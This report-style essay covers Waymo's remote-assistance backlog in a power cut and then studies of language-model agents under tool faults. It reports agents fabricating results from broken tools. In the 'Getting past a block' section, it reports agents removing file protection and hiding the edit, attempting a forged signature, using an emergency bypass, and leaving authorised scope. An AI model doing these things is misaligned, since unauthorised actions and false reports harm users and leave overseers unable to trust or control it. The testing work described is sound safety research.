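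In a power cut, each moving car reaches a dark signal every 5 minutes and requests confirmation at one signal in ten. This adds 16 requests a minute, for a total of 20, which is twice what the desk can answer. The backlog grows as follows:

| Time since the power cut | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 90 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | About 210 | 21 minutes |
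| 60 minutes | About 310 | 31 minutes |
| Eventually | 400 | 40 minutes |

The queue stops growing at 400 because waiting cars make no new requests. By then half the fleet is standing still, and the other half makes 10 requests a minute, as many as the agents can answer.

Doubling the number of agents would only just let the desk keep up. Reducing the requests works better. If the cars requested confirmation at one dark signal in fifty, the total would be 7.2 requests a minute, and the original 10 agents would be enough.

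Acting early also helps. If all the moving cars pull over after 10 minutes and make no more requests, the agents clear the queue in another 9 minutes. If the cars pull over after an hour, clearing it takes 31 minutes.

The example leaves out how stopped cars make matters worse. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so the agents may have to free the blocking cars first. If they answer requests strictly in order of arrival, they could spend their time on cars that still can't move.

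The real ratio of cars to agents is similar. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real figures, because they don't know how often the cars need help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, and all refused to answer.

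### What Waymo changed

Waymo's changes reduce the number of requests and give it earlier warning of a surge. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the hearing that it had increased training for its hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

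These changes should prevent the same backlog, but they also remove a check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the agents used to stop a car from making a dangerous crossing. The blackout marking also applies only to power cuts. If a flood or a street festival caused problems for hundreds of cars at once, they would still all request help.

Remote confirmation can be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can detect that an overloaded help desk hasn't answered, but nothing alerts it to a wrong answer.

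Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A single car that stops and waits for an answer is behaving as designed, so testing one car would not have revealed the problem.

Koopman also warned that an earthquake would cause much worse trouble, and suggested that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the power cut was not unusual, because California often loses power. Both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. SFMTA also asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

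### New rules and later failures

California has since adopted some requirements of this kind. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order driverless cars out of an area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second limit would have ruled out the 53-minute call, but an order to leave doesn't clear cars that are unable to move.

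Stopping a vehicle can create a new danger for its passengers. In Wuhan on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, a police officer said in a video quoted by GDN Online.

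Waiting can also use up the energy a car needs to recover. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that after the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, Waymo cars idled in a traffic jam until their batteries were empty, then blocked the road for hours.

Waymo prepared better for the floods of 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm as it approached, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down. A storm gives more warning than a substation fire, so Waymo's response to the floods is weak evidence of how it would handle another sudden power cut.

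### Checking a fallback in advance

One check is to list everything that the main system and its fallback both need, such as power, a network, sensors or staff. In San Francisco, the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that first responders used to report stuck cars. If the power cut had disabled the mobile network, the cars could not have reached an agent at all. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact, but this works only if a car can pull over without help.

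The designer should also work out how many agents could need the fallback at once, because a test with one agent would not show the delays caused by sharing it. For one delivery robot, the ramp is a reliable alternative to the lift and takes 10 minutes. Suppose the building has 30 robots and the ramp fits only one at a time. If the lift breaks while all 30 have a parcel to deliver, the last parcel arrives after 5 hours, and only the first meets a 15-minute deadline.

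Finally, somebody has to notice when the fallback is failing. A single car's wait could be due to a busy agent or a citywide backlog, but the operator can see the total number of requests. In the help desk example, the operator could set an alarm for two consecutive minutes with more than 10 requests each. If requests are independent, this would give a false alarm about once every three months. In a power cut, it would almost certainly go off within a few minutes.

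The warning must then reach a person who can act on it. During the San Francisco power cut, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive the locations of stuck cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At Cruise, the remote staff seem to have known almost immediately that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then left the dragging out of its written report to the federal regulator. It later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

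## Testing language-model agents with broken tools

The weakness in Waymo's remote assistance became obvious only when the power failed. Engineers can find some problems like this earlier by deliberately making components fail, a method called fault injection. It is especially useful for language-model agents. Designers can inspect a planner's policy in advance because it gives an action for every failure in the planner's model. They have to break a tool to see what a language-model agent does, because a language model contains no such list.

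### How to run the test

A typical test puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most results on unchanged but replaces chosen ones with errors or wrong values. The tester

1. chooses the faults and how long each one lasts,
2. fixes the point in the task where each fault occurs,
3. runs the same tasks without faults, and
4. scores separately whether the agent notices the problem, changes its plan and reaches the goal, and how much effort it wastes.

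Kraishan followed this procedure with 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents use simulated file systems, travel bookings and other services. Three of the four faults were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, which was silent, the tool returned a result of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20–60%. Each fault occurred once, at the first suitable call after a fixed point.

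The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. In 226 of the 1,920 trials, the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and Kraishan left these trials out.

To score whether the agent noticed a fault, another language model read one tool result and the agent's next message, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model was not told whether the result was faulty. To score recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated services with their state after a separate fault-free run by the same agent.

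| Fault | Agent noticed a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three explicit faults. The rate for wrong values was 58.8%, but agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded (first row), so a wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points.

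The fault-free runs matter even more for measuring recovery. Two such runs of the same task by the same model reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time, because the models choose partly at random. With timeouts, the rate was less than 4 points lower, which could be chance. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. A tester who expected every run to match would wrongly conclude that timeouts spoil two tasks in five.

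The other faults may still be harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point fall from 63%, a tester needs about 380 independent runs with the fault and as many without it. Kraishan had 273 to 379 runs per fault, and they weren't fully independent because they shared the same 24 tasks.

Scoring each stage separately showed that the reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. A single success rate would have hidden these differences, because both groups recovered about equally often. Some of the gap in noticing may come from the scoring method, which counted an agent as not noticing a problem if it spotted the problem but didn't mention it.

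### False results reported as facts

A test that checks only the final state can miss errors. If an agent reads a wrong bank balance and passes it on to the user, nothing in the simulated bank changes, so the test also has to check what the agent reports.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, sorted final answers into three groups: correct, fabricated (stating a wrong or unsupported result) and honest failure. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each of which could still be completed another way if a tool failed. Over 2,100 runs with planned faults, the results were:

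| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

The kind of fault affected agents' behavior more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned incomplete data, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. They honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of the runs where access was refused. In one run with incomplete data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750.

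To check that the tool's output was responsible for the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only the output. The fabrication rate was 35.2% when the tool returned misleading partial data and 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal.

Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. Most fabrication happened when the agent accepted a bad result the first time it saw it.

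### Finding another route

ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, varies the routes open to the agent as well as the type of failure. Its 400 tasks use 270 simulated tools and have four structures:

- a single chain of tools with no substitutes,
- a chain in which one step has a simple substitute,
- a chain in which one group of tools can replace another group, and
- a task with several such branches.

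Each task runs once without a failure and once with each combination of explicit or silent, transient or permanent. If a permanent failure leaves no other route, the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting it. Success rates for four of the nine models were:

| Model | No failure | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
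| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The agents did much better on explicit failures that a retry could fix than on those it couldn't. When failures were silent, whether a retry could fix them made little difference. A second call would have fixed the transient ones, but an agent that sees nothing wrong has no reason to call the tool again.

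GPT-5.5, another of the models tested, had a success rate that fell from 70.0% without failures to an average of 31.2% with them. All nine models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so the percentages are better evidence of which failures are hard for agents than of how often a current agent would fail.

Agents recovered best when one step had a simple substitute. They did worse when there was no substitute, and also as the number of alternatives and branches grew. Ten backup tools may therefore not help more than one.

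Zhu and colleagues also compared six models with published sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, the task success rate without failures rose by 17.9 percentage points, 3.66 times as much as the rate of recovery from failures, which rose by 4.9 points. These estimates are rough because the six models came from several developers and differed in training as well as size.

Older models had similar trouble. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, gave agents 4,450 functions for querying databases and made sure each question had at least two solutions. They then disabled a function the agent needed and used an error message to tell the agent to try another. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 71.4% to 41.1%. Agents failed most often because their searches never found the right function. When Qwen 2.5 had only the three relevant functions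 to choose from, disabling a function reduced its accuracy only a little.

The broken-tool task in Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Agent Planning Benchmark*, removes most of this search. In 300 cases, a tool returned an error and a suitable substitute was on the agent's list. Gemini 3 Pro chose the substitute in 78.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.7%, GPT-5 in 76.3% and GPT-4o in 42.3%. The benchmark counts choosing the substitute as the best response, although retrying once can also be sensible if the failure may be temporary.

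Agents that are good at switching tools don't necessarily stop when they can't complete a task. In another part of the same benchmark, Sun and colleagues removed a tool that the task required. GPT-5 correctly declined in 75% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 16%.

### Why one warning helped and another did not

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the agent's instructions. In ToolMaze, a warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on silent transient failures from 5.8% to 27.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 6.8% to 43.3%. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check briefly after each call whether the result was as expected. The line made no measurable difference. With silent faults, agents noticed a problem in 60.6% of trials without it and 59.6% with it.

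One likely reason is that the ToolMaze warning contained more than a request to check. It listed faults to look for (missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types), mentioned that other combinations of tools might do the same job, and instructed the agent to stop and report the failure if nothing worked. The standard instructions required the agent to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping.

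The advice on what to do next seems to have mattered as well as the advice on what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on explicit transient failures rose from 49.0% to 75.5%, even though explicit errors are hard to miss. The line Kraishan added contained no advice on what to do next, and it left the recovery rate unchanged too.

The silent faults differed too. Many of the ToolMaze faults are visible in the result itself, such as an impossible physical quantity or a missing field, but a fuel reading that is wrong by 30% may look normal unless the agent compares it with something else. The models also differed. Kraishan tried the extra line only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and even the ToolMaze warning hardly helped MiniMax-M2.7 with silent failures. Giving both warnings to the same models, with the same faults, would separate these explanations.

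Kaynar and colleagues found a similar limit. An instruction never to make up data reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when a file was inaccessible, but left it at about 40% when the data was incomplete. An agent can follow such an instruction only if it detects that something is missing.

A warning could also make agents distrust working tools. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only on tasks that contained a failure, so they did not measure this effect. A designer should also test the warning on fault-free tasks before adopting it.

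### Faults taken from real reports

The tests so far used faults that researchers picked or spread evenly over a grid. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their faults on problems developers had reported. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and used a language model to classify them. The threads contained 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration.

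The test drew its faults in the same proportions: 91.3% permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Explicit errors made up 71.2%. These figures reflect the faults people report rather than all the faults that occur, since few developers report an error that disappears on the next attempt. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mixture a stress test.

The experiment used 25 tasks, two open models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) and three agent frameworks, which are the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

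Much of that fall may have been unavoidable. A permanent fault affected every tool from the first call, so in most runs the agent never received a usable result. Nobody measured how much was unavoidable, so the scores don't show how gracefully the agents degraded. The ToolMaze tasks with substitutes are a better test of recovery because a good agent could still have succeeded.

The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also completed fewer of its runs with faults (91.1%, against 95.6% for the smaller model), although that difference could be chance. Like the ToolMaze comparison, this suggests that using a bigger model isn't a reliable way to cope with broken tools. But two models from one family are weak evidence, and the uncertainty is wide enough that greater size could still help moderately.

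In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the larger model never determined whether a fault was permanent. It usually attributed the failure to how it had made the call, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. In one run, it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### Getting past a block

Some agents respond to a failure with an unauthorised workaround. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to edit a file and found it was read-only. Its instructions included a policy on protected files. The agent removed the protection, made the edit and never told the user.

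When a tool rejects an action, an agent may try another way to finish the task. In an example from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent based on Gemma 4 26B had to release 14 orders but lacked a required signature. It tried to sign in another person's name. When the signing tool rejected this, the agent released the orders through an emergency option.

Permission errors are difficult to handle because a file may be inaccessible by mistake or because somebody wants to protect it. In one test by Kaynar and colleagues, agents were able and allowed to repair the permissions on a blocked file, and DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. If the owner had locked the file deliberately, the same command would have been a violation, but a test that scored only the answer would still have rewarded it.

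*ScopeBench* (2026) shows how much such a score can miss. It gives agents security-testing tasks that they cannot complete without leaving the authorised area. Checking only the submitted result missed 331 runs in which the agent left that area. In 46 of them, the agent obtained the answer through a forbidden action but never submitted it. In the other 285, it failed to get the answer. For Claude Opus 4.8, the check caught 17 of the 54 runs with a violation.

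The wording of a task can affect how often an agent takes unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took such actions in 0.0% of runs when the instructions stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when they didn't. In the same experiment, rates were lower in a framework that asks the user before continuing than in more permissive ones.

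A tester should therefore include both blocks that the agent may repair and blocks that it must respect, and state in the instructions which are which. The tester should also record every action, since the final result may look the same whether or not the agent respected the blocks it was meant to.

### How to score an honest stop

Many scoring systems give an agent that stops and honestly reports a problem the same score as one that fails in an ordinary way, or a lower one. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, the agent reported that a map search was unavailable, offered to try something else, and scored 0 on every measure. In another, the agent was supposed to use a conversion tool but did all the conversions from memory, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The researchers added a stricter measure that gives no credit for an answer if the agent hardly used the right tools.

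A fair score depends on whether the agent still had an authorised way to reach the goal:

| What the agent did | Authorised route available | No authorised route available |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal by an authorised route | Full marks | Not possible |
| Stopped and accurately reported the failure | Some marks | Full marks |
| Reached the goal by an unauthorised route | Fail | Fail |
| Reported a result it did not have | Fail, with a penalty | Fail, with a penalty |

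ToolMaze already follows the second row when no route remains. When a permission is denied, *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) passes an agent only if it reports the refusal and attempts no workaround.

The size of the penalty for fabrication affects which agent looks best. Suppose the tests by Kaynar and colleagues were scored with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an honest failure and −2 for a fabrication. Over 100 runs, DeepSeek-V4 would score about 57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 25, although their rates of correct answers differ by less than 5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B would score −4 and the 8B version −33, both worse than the 0 for an agent that stopped every time.

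That is reasonable if a false answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. It also lets an agent earn a decent score by giving up easily. The test should therefore include plenty of tasks with working tools or a usable substitute, and deduct marks when the agent gives up on them.

To earn credit for stopping, an agent should report which step failed, why it failed, and what the agent has already changed. In an example of good behaviour from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the agent told the user that a file was read-only and that an earlier edit had already gone through. The user could then decide whether to unlock the file. If the user unlocks it and asks the agent to continue, the next edit is no longer a violation.

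### Measures that reduce these failures

PALADIN trains agents before deployment on examples in which tools return errors and the agent recovers. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. The training used execution errors, so the result is little evidence of how well agents handle tools that return plausible but wrong values.

Other remedies belong in the framework, which can repeat a failed call without relying on the model to decide. Mazumder and Lia tested this on a Llama model, the weakest of their five agents. They recorded all the tool results from a run without faults, replayed them with one fault, then added a remedy and replayed the same fault. Automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. With out-of-date data, the agent passed only 3 or 4 times in 10 whatever the remedy.

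Retries also need a limit, for the same reason that the delivery robot should give up on the lift after three missed calls. A framework can count identical failures and block the thirteenth attempt, even if the model would otherwise make a small change and try again.

The choice of framework may matter too. In the MCP study, faults cost agents in the LangChain framework 4.3 points, and agents in the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Iannillo and colleagues regard this as only suggestive. One difference was barely significant, the other was not significant, and one framework encountered far more faults because it made more calls. That framework usually switched to a different tool after a failure, which helps little when every tool is broken but could help when a substitute works.

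A separate program can check the answer before the user sees it. The monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues checks that the answer's main figures appear in the tool results and recalculates totals from the data the agent retrieved. It also uses a stronger language model, which intervenes after errors and verifies that the agent has answered the right question. If the monitor finds a problem, it lists the corrections needed and allows the agent one revision.

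With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version of the monitor, which only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with the half that the agent received, so the monitor would need independent information, such as the full table's row count, to catch the error. A designer should require a check against such information before an irreversible action, even if the tool has reported no error.
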